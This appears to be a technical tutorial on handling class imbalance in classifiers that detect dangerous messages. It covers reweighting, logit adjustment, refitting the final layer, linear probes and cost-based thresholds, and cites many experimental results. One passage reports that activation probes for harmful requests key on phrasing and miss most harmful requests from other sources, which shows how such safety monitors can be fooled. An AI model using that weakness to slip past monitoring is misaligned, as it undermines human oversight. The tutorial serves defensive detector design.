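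A detector with one benign and one dangerous class has only one distinction to learn, between common and rare. That distinction can't be learned later than any other, so the model gives no reason to reweight such a detector. This doesn't show that reweighting won't help, because the model leaves out the inputs and so can't show which features carry over to new messages. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave behaviour on test data, and losses other than the squared one, to future work.

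### When rare classes merge

With several rare classes, imbalance can do more than cause a delay. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a similar model in which training adjusts the features and the final layer freely, within a limit on their size. When all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution places every class equally far from every other. When the imbalance becomes extreme, the rare classes merge. The final layer ends up with nearly the same weights for each of them, so it can no longer tell them apart. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse, which they predicted from the model and then confirmed in experiments.

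The limit on size explains why the rare classes can merge here but always separate eventually in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model. Scores in their model can grow forever, so the network eventually learns even a distinction supported by ten examples. With limited size, separating two tiny classes reduces the total loss by very little, so training favours separating the common classes. Oversampling the rare classes can prevent the collapse because it increases the loss from confusing them. Ordinary training has features of both models, since it usually penalises large parameters and stops after a limited time.

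A detector might sort messages into benign, biological, chemical and cyber, after training on a million benign examples and a hundred of each harmful class. If the three harmful classes merge, the detector may still separate dangerous messages from benign ones but fail to distinguish the types of harm. This is a serious fault if biological requests go to a specialist reviewer, or if the developer wants a lower threshold for them than for hacking. It matters much less if the system blocks all three alike, and labelled harmful classes can't merge if there is only one.

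An alternative to oversampling is to split the work between two classifiers. The first separates harmful messages from benign ones and can learn from the natural mix. The second is trained only on harmful messages and learns to tell the three kinds apart. Without the benign messages, its classes are the same size, so neither the delay nor the collapse should occur.

### What the recent comparisons measured

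Most of the newer evidence for intervening during training comes from tasks with many classes. The value of intervening depends on how it compares with a simple correction after ordinary training.

Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*. Balanced Softmax is the logit-adjusted loss that Terven and colleagues used. During training, but not prediction, it adds the logarithm of each class's size to that class's score. The added term is larger for common classes, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this term by a number *β*, tuned for each dataset. They compared this method with several corrections applied to an ordinarily trained network, including post-hoc logit adjustment, which subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of each class's share from that class's score. The table shows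 recall averaged over all classes, in percent.

| | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9 | 22.7 | 64.7 |
| Retrained final layer | 49.5 | 27.7 | 68.3 |
| Normalised weights | 49.9 | 29.7 | 68.8 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 50.3 | 29.2 | 69.5 |
| Balanced Softmax (*β* = 1) | 51.1 | 29.4 | 69.4 |
| Tuned *β* | 51.6 | 30.1 | 70.2 |

Post-hoc adjustment alone achieved 81% to 88% of the gain from the tuned loss. The tuned loss's remaining advantage is 0.7 to 1.3 points, and some of it may come from the tuning. On Places-LT, Zhu and colleagues chose *β* = 1.3 because it gave the highest recall on the test images, which inflates the result. With *β* fixed at 1, the loss's advantage over post-hoc adjustment shrinks to 0.8 points on ImageNet-LT and disappears on iNaturalist.

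The best evidence for the training loss comes from ImageNet-LT, where the tuned version recognised 32.9% of rare-class images, against 28.2% with post-hoc adjustment, while recall on common classes was only 0.3 points lower. Merely shifting predictions towards rare classes would probably have lowered common-class recall more, so the features may be slightly better. On Places-LT, recall rose by 6.3 points on rare classes but fell by 1.9 on common ones, which looks more like a stronger correction of the same kind as post-hoc adjustment.

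Terven and colleagues also found an advantage for the corrected loss, but they did not test post-hoc adjustment. On all four datasets, networks trained with Balanced Softmax had an overall accuracy 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than networks with natural features and a retrained final layer. When the Balanced Softmax network's final layer was also retrained, both networks had an overall accuracy of 49.4% on ImageNet-LT, but the Balanced Softmax network was more accurate on rare classes (45.1% versus 32.5%) and less accurate on common classes (54.5% versus 65.2%).

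This can't be credited to the features, because the two versions also used different losses for retraining. The new final layer was trained on every class equally often, but its loss still contained the term for class size. Either measure alone would correct for the imbalance, and together they overcorrect in favour of the rare classes. On Places-LT the network was more accurate on rare classes (28.4%) than on common ones (26.2%). Terven and colleagues note that they did not test other losses for this step. Much of the gain on rare classes probably comes from a shift in the decision thresholds.

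The strength of the weights matters too. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 at three levels of imbalance. With 50 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, weighting by the inverse of class size raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7%. At a ratio of 100 it lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 38.2%, and at 200 from 36.8% to 25.3%. Weights based on the square root of class size lowered accuracy by only about one point at the highest ratio. In the example of a million messages a day, the ratio is 9,999, so full inverse weights seem like a poor first choice.

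Wang and colleagues' own method adjusts the weights throughout training so that the weighted losses of the classes in each batch are roughly equal, then gives extra weight to classes that appear in few batches. This gained 6 to 7 points over ordinary training at all three ratios. However, their main comparisons include no post-hoc adjustment, and on ImageNet-LT the method raised accuracy only from 44.1% to 46.4%, with 8.3% accuracy on rare classes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, post-hoc adjustment raised accuracy to 50.3% from a similar starting point. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups may differ, but it shows why a new weighting scheme needs post-hoc adjustment as a baseline.

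For pretrained models, the most relevant results come from biology. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained networks to identify cell types from gene activity. They tried six losses on three datasets, with three runs of each combination, and called a cell type rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data. Class-balanced loss, a form of reweighting that discounts additional examples in large classes, raised precision on rare types by 3.1 points and recall by 5.4. A logit-adjusted loss raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six.

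Lowering a threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so a gain in both suggests a better ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose, from 0.712 with the ordinary loss to 0.734 with the class-balanced one. That difference is small compared with the variation between networks and datasets, and the average for the ordinary loss omits three of its 27 runs. The benefit also varied by dataset. The macro F1 score rose from 0.656 to 0.716 on data from multiple sclerosis patients but fell slightly on another dataset, Zheng68K.

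Dong and Zhong infer that the logit-adjusted loss mostly moved the decision threshold. They applied that loss during training and tested no correction afterwards, so their result doesn't show that reweighting beats post-hoc adjustment. Another method, LDAM, which gives rare classes wider margins, had one of the best records on F1 but the worst area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A better score under the default decision rule therefore need not mean a better ranking.

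For one cell type in this benchmark, fitting a new classifier to features learned without reweighting raised the F1 score about as much as reweighting did. With the ordinary loss, the Geneformer network never identified microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain, and its F1 score was 0 in every run. With either class-balanced loss or inverse-frequency weights, it scored between 0.84 and 0.87. Dong and Zhong also froze the features from ordinary training and fitted a new linear classifier to them, which scored 0.844. The ordinary features already distinguished microglia from other cells, but the original final layer didn't use them to do so. Dong and Zhong fitted and tested the new classifier on different portions of the test cells, so its score isn't strictly comparable, but a rise from 0 to 0.844 is hard to explain if the features were the problem.

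### Deciding when to rebalance

A developer can start with the option that takes the least work, which is to train on the natural mix and then refit the final layer or correct the scores. They can then choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share of benign messages and record the recall on held-out dangerous messages. Any rebalanced classifier has to beat this result.

The developer should rebalance moderately, for example with square-root weights or a logit-adjusted loss. Because the effect of weights changes during training, the developer should save the network at several points and choose between these versions on a separate validation set. The rebalanced classifier also needs its own threshold. Suppose that at the default threshold it catches 90 of 100 dangerous messages and flags 2% of benign ones, while a classifier trained without rebalancing catches 60 and flags 0.1%. These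 figures do not show which is better, because the two classifiers flag different shares of benign messages. If both catch about 75 once their thresholds are set to flag 0.5% of benign messages, rebalancing has only moved the threshold. If the rebalanced one catches 88 and the other 75, and the gap persists over several training runs, rebalancing has improved how well the classifier ranks dangerous messages above benign ones.

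The improvement may still come from the final layer, so the developer can run the freeze-and-refit test on both networks and compare recall again at the same false-positive rate. If the gap closes, the features learned without rebalancing were good enough, and refitting the final layer solves the problem. If the gap remains, rebalancing has produced better features and is worth keeping. The developer of a detector for several harms also needs to check how often it mistakes one harm for another. If it finds harmful messages but confuses the kinds, the rare classes may have merged, and oversampling them or training a second classifier is worth trying.

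Sometimes neither version finds enough of the dangerous messages. Comparing recall on the training examples with recall on new ones helps explain why. On Places-LT, Zhu and colleagues' tuned network recognised 85% of rare-class training images and 82% of common-class ones. On new images, it recognised only 25% of the rare classes and 35% of the common ones. The network already recognised the rare-class training images about as well as the common ones, so giving them more weight could improve little. On their most imbalanced dataset, where the largest class has 50,550 training images and the smallest has one, the tuned loss raised recall on rare classes from 0.3% to 3.3%.

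Dong and Zhong's results suggest that reweighting helps most when a class is small but not tiny. Among 19 rare cell types, those with fewer training examples gained more from a change of loss (the correlation between the gain and the logarithm of the number of examples was −0.77). The correlation probably overstates the pattern, because they picked the best of six losses for each type after seeing the test results, and scores for small classes vary more by chance. They left out four types that did badly under every loss. Two of these had only three training examples each, and two simpler methods that worked directly on the gene data, without a pretrained network, also failed on both.

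When Dong and Zhong fitted new linear classifiers to the frozen features, the F1 scores for those two types rose to between 0.18 and 0.47. They conclude that the losses had left usable information in the features. But the new classifiers were also trained on more labelled cells, roughly 27 of one type and 66 of the other instead of three. The result therefore also supports collecting more examples, even if the developer uses them only to refit the final layer.

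Artificial examples are not a reliable substitute. When Terven and colleagues generated extra points in feature space, near the boundary between each class and its closest competitor, accuracy on rare classes fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suggest this happened because a rare class's closest competitor is usually a common class, so the artificial points pulled the rare class towards the common one.

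Two tests can show what kind of data a detector lacks. In the first, the developer trains on half of the dangerous examples and then on all of them. If recall on new messages is higher with the full set, more examples of the same kind should help. In the second, the developer leaves every example from one team of testers, or of one method of attack, out of training and measures how many of them the detector catches. If it catches few of these but most of the messages from sources it has trained on, the developer needs examples from new sources, and more from the old ones will do little.

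## Refitting only the final layer

A hundred dangerous messages may be too few to train a whole network but enough to fit its final layer, because the features already exist and only their weights have to change. Kang and colleagues froze the features and refitted the final layer to find out where the gains from rebalancing come from. Other researchers retrain the last layer to repair classifiers that rely on the wrong cues. Training a linear probe on a language model is much the same procedure.

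### The procedure

The developer runs each example through the frozen network once and saves its features. The rest is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For an example with features *h*, the new layer's score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, with weights *w* and bias *b*. With *y* = 1 for dangerous examples and *y* = −1 for benign ones, the fit chooses the *w* and *b* that minimise

sum over examples of *c* × ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)) + *λ* × (size of *w*)

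Here *c* is the weight of the example, which is 1 unless the developer reweights the classes, and *λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large weights.

The penalty matters because there are often more features than examples. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted an image network with 2,048 features on about 500 images. With so many weights, a final layer can usually fit the refit data perfectly and still do badly on new images. They used an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Without it, accuracy on their hardest group of images fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. They also rescaled every feature to the same mean and spread so that the penalty would apply equally to all of them.

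The strength of the penalty is often the only setting to choose, but choosing it requires labelled examples held out from the fit. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted candidates on half of their held-out data, compared them on the other half, and then refitted on all of it with the best setting. Cross-validation uses scarce examples more fully. With 20 dangerous messages, a developer can make five groups of four, fit on 16 messages and test on the remaining four, and repeat this until every group has been tested. The final fit then uses all 20. Rewordings of the same message should stay in one group, or memorisation can inflate the test score. With only a handful of examples, the developer can fix the settings in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025).

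### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the two mismatched combinations have only 184 and 56 images out of about 4,800. The background is therefore a spurious cue, one that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

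An ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey did little better, at 95.5%. Grey backgrounds also raised the accuracy of a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, from 38.4% to 94%. The networks trained on ordinary backgrounds had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their predictions. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits this explanation.

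Removing the backgrounds makes the task easier but doesn't repair the classifier. To repair it, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on equal numbers of images from all four combinations, a method they call deep feature reweighting. They kept every image from the smallest group, drew random subsets of the others, and averaged the weights from ten fits. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Its Waterbirds baseline comes from separate training runs, so it differs slightly from 73.8%.

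| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Refit on reused training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Refit on held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious cue. The CivilComments task is the closest to a safety classifier's task. A BERT-based network labels online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the spurious cue. Refitting helped there too, but the network still misclassified three in ten comments in the worst group.

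Refitting also lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, with each group weighted by its frequency in training. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so it is useful evidence as long as the mix stays the same.

Balancing the classes alone did not solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried Kang and colleagues' class-balanced refit, worst-group accuracy was only 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA. Even with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, most waterbirds still appear against water. If most of a detector's dangerous training messages are blunt and most of its harmless ones are polite, bluntness will still predict danger after the classes are balanced. The refit data needs polite dangerous messages and blunt harmless ones.

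### Why held-out data works better

Held-out data gave better results than reused training data in every column of the table. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, this is because the network adjusts its features during training until it fits the particular rare examples in the training set, so their features no longer resemble those of new images of the same kind. A final layer fitted to these examples is then applied to features with a different distribution. In plots of the Waterbirds features, the rare groups visibly shifted between the refit data and the test data when the refit reused training images, but not when it used held-out ones.

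The table's comparison is not quite fair on Waterbirds, because the held-out data contains more mismatched birds. The smallest group in the training data has 56 images, so a balanced refit set drawn from it has only 224, against about 500 from the held-out data. Another experiment avoids this problem by leaving the rare groups out when training the features, then using those same training images for the refit. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments and from 71.5% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. It hardly changed on Waterbirds (90.2% against 89.9%), so the gain from held-out data on that dataset may come mostly from having more images.

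Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the share of rare groups in the training data and in the refit data while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting on fresh data gave a clear gain only when that data was better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results of refitting at a given balance had a correlation above 0.9 with the results of training a whole network at the same balance. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a balanced dataset by balancing only the small refit set.

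These results give a developer with a hundred dangerous messages a reason to hold some back for the refit, even though that leaves fewer for learning the features.

### When the wrong cue survives

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried deep feature reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images in their training data show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches into malignant images to create examples for the refit and the test. The table shows accuracy in percent.

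| | Ordinary training | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The refit caught many more cancers, but false alarms on benign lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. A lower threshold would have moved all four numbers in the same directions. Malignant images made up 12% of the training data and half of the refit data, which by itself pushes scores towards "malignant". Le and colleagues did not test how much of the gain they could have achieved by lowering the original network's threshold.

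The refit does not seem to have made the classifier ignore patches, because accuracy afterwards was higher with a patch than without one for both malignant and benign lesions. If the classifier treated all patches alike, a patch should raise accuracy for one class and lower it for the other, so it may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues examined individual features by mapping which part of an image activated them. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and the refit gave many of the patch features a weight of zero. But some mixed features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and the refit kept some of these. The final layer has one weight for each feature, so it can't keep a mixed feature's response to the lesion and remove its response to the patch, although other features may partly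 cancel the patch response. The evidence for mixed features is a few example images, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

Sometimes the network has not learned the needed feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves, called Dominoes. The top half shows a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the top half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting recovered the information in the bottom half almost completely.

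When the top half always agreed with the label, the result depended on how hard the bottom half was to learn. Refitting still gave 99% worst-group accuracy for sevens and nines. For cars and trucks, it did about as well as refitting a network trained on the top digits alone, which scored 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the digit always predicted the label, the network could fit the training data without learning about vehicles. When the digit disagreed with the label in just 1% of the training images, the network learned to tell cars from trucks. A detector's feature training should therefore include some examples that break each suspected shortcut, even if most of them are held back for the refit.

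A large language model has learned about far more than any set of harmful requests contains, so it is less likely to lack a feature the probe needs, but the probe can still use the wrong features. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but the probes detected only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two collections from other sources.

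To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was 99.5% accurate on the original data labelled only 20.6% of these requests as harmless. When they also changed the phrasing, it got 96.0% right. The probe had relied heavily on phrasing, much as the bird classifier relied on backgrounds.

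The benign training examples came from general collections of instructions, not from harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. The obvious remedy is to add such matched examples to the refit data, but Wang and colleagues' experiments do not show whether it would work. Existing probes for lying and deception also differ mainly in their training data, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). One was trained on a single pair of answers and another on 129,776 responses.

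### How much of a pretrained model to change

A developer who starts from a pretrained model can freeze it and fit only a final layer, or fine-tune the model as well. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared these options on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Full fine-tuning changed all of the roughly 86 million parameters in CLIP's image network. Light fine-tuning kept those parameters frozen and trained small added modules with about 0.6 million parameters. All versions used a logit-adjusted loss to correct for class size. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in percent.

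| | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new final layer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Light fine-tuning | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

Fitting only the final layer and fine-tuning everything gave the same overall accuracy, but full fine-tuning was 14 points worse on rare classes. On Places-LT the gap was 12 points. The design of the added modules mattered less than keeping the change small. When Shi and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small, arbitrary selection of CLIP's own parameters, accuracy on rare classes was 72.2%.

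Their explanation resembles the one for held-out data. Full fine-tuning packed the training images of each rare class tightly together in feature space, but new images of the same class landed further out. A correction for class size assumes that only the frequency of a class differs between training and use, not how it looks. If new examples of a rare class fall where the network saw few of that class in training, the network underestimates their probability, and correcting for frequency does not fix this. An exact correction would also need the ratio of the class's feature distribution in training to its distribution in use, which a developer can't estimate from a handful of examples.

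Ordinary overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, does not fully explain the ranking. With the best learning rate for each method, the gap on rare classes was smaller for full fine-tuning (20.7 points) than for the new final layer (24.5 points), but the new final layer did much better on new images. Full fine-tuning was also more sensitive to the learning rate, and its gap grew to 42.6 points at the rate Shi and colleagues used for light fine-tuning.

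On iNaturalist, where the task is to tell 8,142 species apart, retraining only the final layer gave the lowest accuracy on rare species, at 62.1%, compared with 72.7% for full fine-tuning and 81.1% for light fine-tuning. Without further training, CLIP could place an organism in the right kingdom or phylum but did poorly on species. Frozen features are enough only if the model already learned the relevant distinction in pretraining. A language model very likely separates baking from pathogen work, but it may not separate a routine laboratory protocol from a dangerous variant. A developer who needs such fine distinctions should try both light fine-tuning and a probe, and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate.

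### A few dangerous examples and many benign ones

Probes on frozen models take little compute to run, which is why they are central to the misuse-detection proposals that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews. They also need few examples, but a developer with five dangerous examples and thousands of benign ones still has to decide how many benign ones to use. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared using all the benign examples with using only as many benign examples as dangerous ones.

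Several kinds of probe were trained on two tasks. One was to detect spam e-mail from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 ordinary e-mails as negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest answers as negatives. The results are averaged over ten random splits of the data, and the tests used equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table shows how much the five best probes gained from using all the negatives, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

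| | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 positives | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam, 50–150 positives | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty, 1–10 positives | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty, 50–150 positives | +0.007 | +0.041 |

With very few positives, the extra negatives clearly improved the ranking. A probe fitted to five spam e-mails and five ordinary ones can separate them in countless ways, many of them based on incidental differences such as length or topic. Adding more ordinary e-mails rules out many of these separations. With 50 or more positives, the balanced set already contains 50 or more negatives, and the improvement in AUROC almost disappears.

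The benefit did not clearly extend to text-message spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the e-mail probes on text messages, using all the negatives lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.059 with 50 to 150. AUROC rose by 0.012 in the first case and fell by 0.011 in the second. A likely reason is that 1,750 ordinary e-mails provide much more information about e-mail than about text messages. Adding benign examples from every channel a detector will cover may therefore help more than adding further examples from one channel.

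The tasks were also fairly easy. Spam is a familiar concept to language models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly. And the 1% false-positive rate is high for a detector of rare harms.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini to write additional spam e-mails from the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples with these e-mails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, performance generally fell, especially when there were very few real ones. Some of the generated e-mails were nearly identical, and the researchers suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's style.

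In their work on deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by dropping common examples than by repeating rare ones, which seems to favor discarding data. On CelebA with held-out data, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with dropping and 67.7% with repetition. But the two versions also used different penalties, and only the dropping version averaged the weights from ten fits. Each fit used a different random subset, so the final weights reflected many more common images than any one fit used. A developer worried about a shortcut can do the same with benign messages by fitting several probes on different balanced subsets and averaging their weights.

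### Weighting one layer or the whole network

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes with a class-balanced loss, which gives the two classes equal total weight however many examples each has. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted 350 times as much as each negative. Both versions of the linear probe therefore gave positives half of the total weight, and they differed only in how many different negatives they saw. The study is an argument against discarding negatives, but it does not test whether to weight the final layer, so it does not show that the natural mix is best for a probe. The only related comparison they report is between a weighted loss and drawing the positives more often, and the weighted loss worked better.

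Weighting is less risky in a final layer because it can't change the frozen features. If the log-odds of harm are a linear function of the features and there is plenty of data, counting each positive *k* times adds ln *k* to every score (about 5.9 for a weight of 350). This keeps the ranking the same, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. With few examples or a poorer fit, weighting also changes the direction of *w*, which may improve or worsen the ranking. In either case, the developer can refit the layer on the same features without weights in seconds.

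Weighting the loss when training a whole network changes every layer, and undoing those changes requires retraining. Hill and colleagues found that weighting the rarer class throughout training on CelebA gave poor worst-group accuracy. When they refitted only the final layer of that network on class-balanced data, its worst-group accuracy came within one standard deviation of that of the best network trained with any form of class balancing. They attribute the difference to instability in training the whole network, which a linear fit on fixed features avoids. The recovery also means that weighting the loss for a whole network can leave its features usable.

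A weighted final layer can still overfit. When five positive examples carry half of the total weight, one wrong label among them matters as much as 350 wrong labels among the negatives. Large weights on the positives also make the penalty weaker relative to the loss on those examples, so the developer should choose the penalty's strength after setting the weights.

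## Correcting scores for base rates and costs

A classifier trained on data that is 10% harmful learns that base rate, so its probabilities will be far too high on a service where one message in 10,000 is harmful, however good its features are. The developer can correct this after training by using Bayes' rule to calculate a constant and adding it to the scores. The developer can then set the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is.

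### Deriving the correction

Bayes' rule relates the probability that an input *x* belongs to class *y* to the base rate of that class:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*) / P(*x*)

Here P(*x* | *y*) measures how typical the input is of the class, and P(*y*) is the base rate. P(*x*) is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which class wins. Training with the standard loss drives the score for each class towards the logarithm of P(*y* | *x*), give or take a number shared by all classes. Ideally, then,

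score for *y* = ln P(*x* | *y*) + ln P_train(*y*) + shared number

The base rate is a separate term in this sum, so a developer can take out the one from training and put in the one from use:

corrected score = score − ln P_train(*y*) + ln P_use(*y*)

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for any known mix of classes. To minimize balanced error, researchers treat all classes as equally common, so the last term is the same for every class and drops out. The result is post-hoc logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) proves that with perfect probabilities no other rule has a lower balanced error. On ImageNet-LT, where the largest class has 256 times as many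 images as the smallest, the correction raises the smallest class's score by ln 256, or about 5.5, relative to the largest's.

With two classes, subtracting the benign score from the harmful one gives a single score, the log-odds of harm, and the correction becomes

corrected log-odds = log-odds − ln(odds of harm in training) + ln(odds of harm in use)

The correction adds the same constant to every message's score, so the order of the messages and the AUROC don't change. Raising every score by 2 and flagging at 0 is the same as leaving the scores alone and flagging at −2. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that logit adjustment is equivalent to moving the threshold in the two-class case. The correction is useful because it turns scores into probabilities that fit the service's base rate, which the developer can then weigh against costs.

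When a detector sorts messages into benign, biological, chemical and cyber, the correction gives each class its own constant, so the predicted class can change for some messages. The correction can also change how messages rank by their probability of being biological. Two messages with the same probability may have different runners-up, and the correction adjusts a chemical runner-up differently from a benign one.

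### Putting a price on errors

A probability alone does not determine whether to flag a message. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for this from expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

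*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Only the ratio matters, so a developer doesn't have to assign a dollar value to either error.

The simple formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If they do, c_FP is the extra cost of flagging a benign message rather than passing it, and c_FN is the extra cost of passing a harmful message rather than flagging it. For example, if a person reviews every flagged message, the review time adds to c_FP. It also reduces c_FN, because harmful messages that are flagged need review too.

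Elkan warns that such cost tables are easy to get wrong. One that came with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The table counted the missed profit as a loss when the bank refused a good customer, but left out the profit when the bank lent to one.

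Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is at least about 2%. Similarly, a single harm detector that gives accurate probabilities can use a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about shoplifting.

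### The million messages again

Suppose the detector that screens a million messages a day was trained on data that is 10% harmful. The odds of harm are 1 to 9 in training and 1 to 9,999 in use, and their natural logarithms are −2.20 and −9.21. The correction is the second logarithm minus the first, or −7.01.

A message with a score of 5 has a 99.3% chance of being harmful on the training scale. Its corrected score is −2.01, which is a chance of about 12%. The original score is strong evidence of harm and raises the odds by a factor of more than 1,300, but harm is so rare on the service that the message is still probably benign.

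Flagging it may still be right. The table gives Elkan's threshold for four cost ratios, first as a corrected probability and then as the equivalent probability on the training scale.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Corrected threshold | Same threshold on the training scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

A developer who leaves the classifier uncorrected and flags everything above 0.5 is treating a miss as about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible, but it is an accident of the training data, 10% of which was harmful. With the same threshold, the ratio would have been 9,999 if the developer had trained on an even split, and one if the developer had used natural data. Provost (2001), in *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, complained that researchers had also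 overlooked this in experiments, changing the mix of classes without recalculating the threshold, which called their results into question.

The better of the two thresholds compared at the start also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The higher threshold produces 20 misses and about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the lower one produces 5 misses and about 10,000 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the higher threshold's errors are equivalent to about 21,000 false alarms a day and the lower threshold's to about 15,000, so the lower one is better. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are about 3,000 and 10,500, and the higher one is better.

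Elkan also showed how to build a cost ratio into the training data. To make the usual cutoff of 0.5 act like a threshold of *t*, the developer multiplies the number of benign examples by *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 1/1,001, this means keeping one benign example in 1,000. Elkan recommended instead training on the data as given and computing decisions from the probabilities, because changing the proportion of benign examples hardly affected the standard methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so the change affects only its base rates. The way a decision tree splits the data barely depends on the proportion. The proportion does change the features a neural network learns, but the experiments on photographs and on BERT mostly support the same advice.

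### What a class weight does to the score

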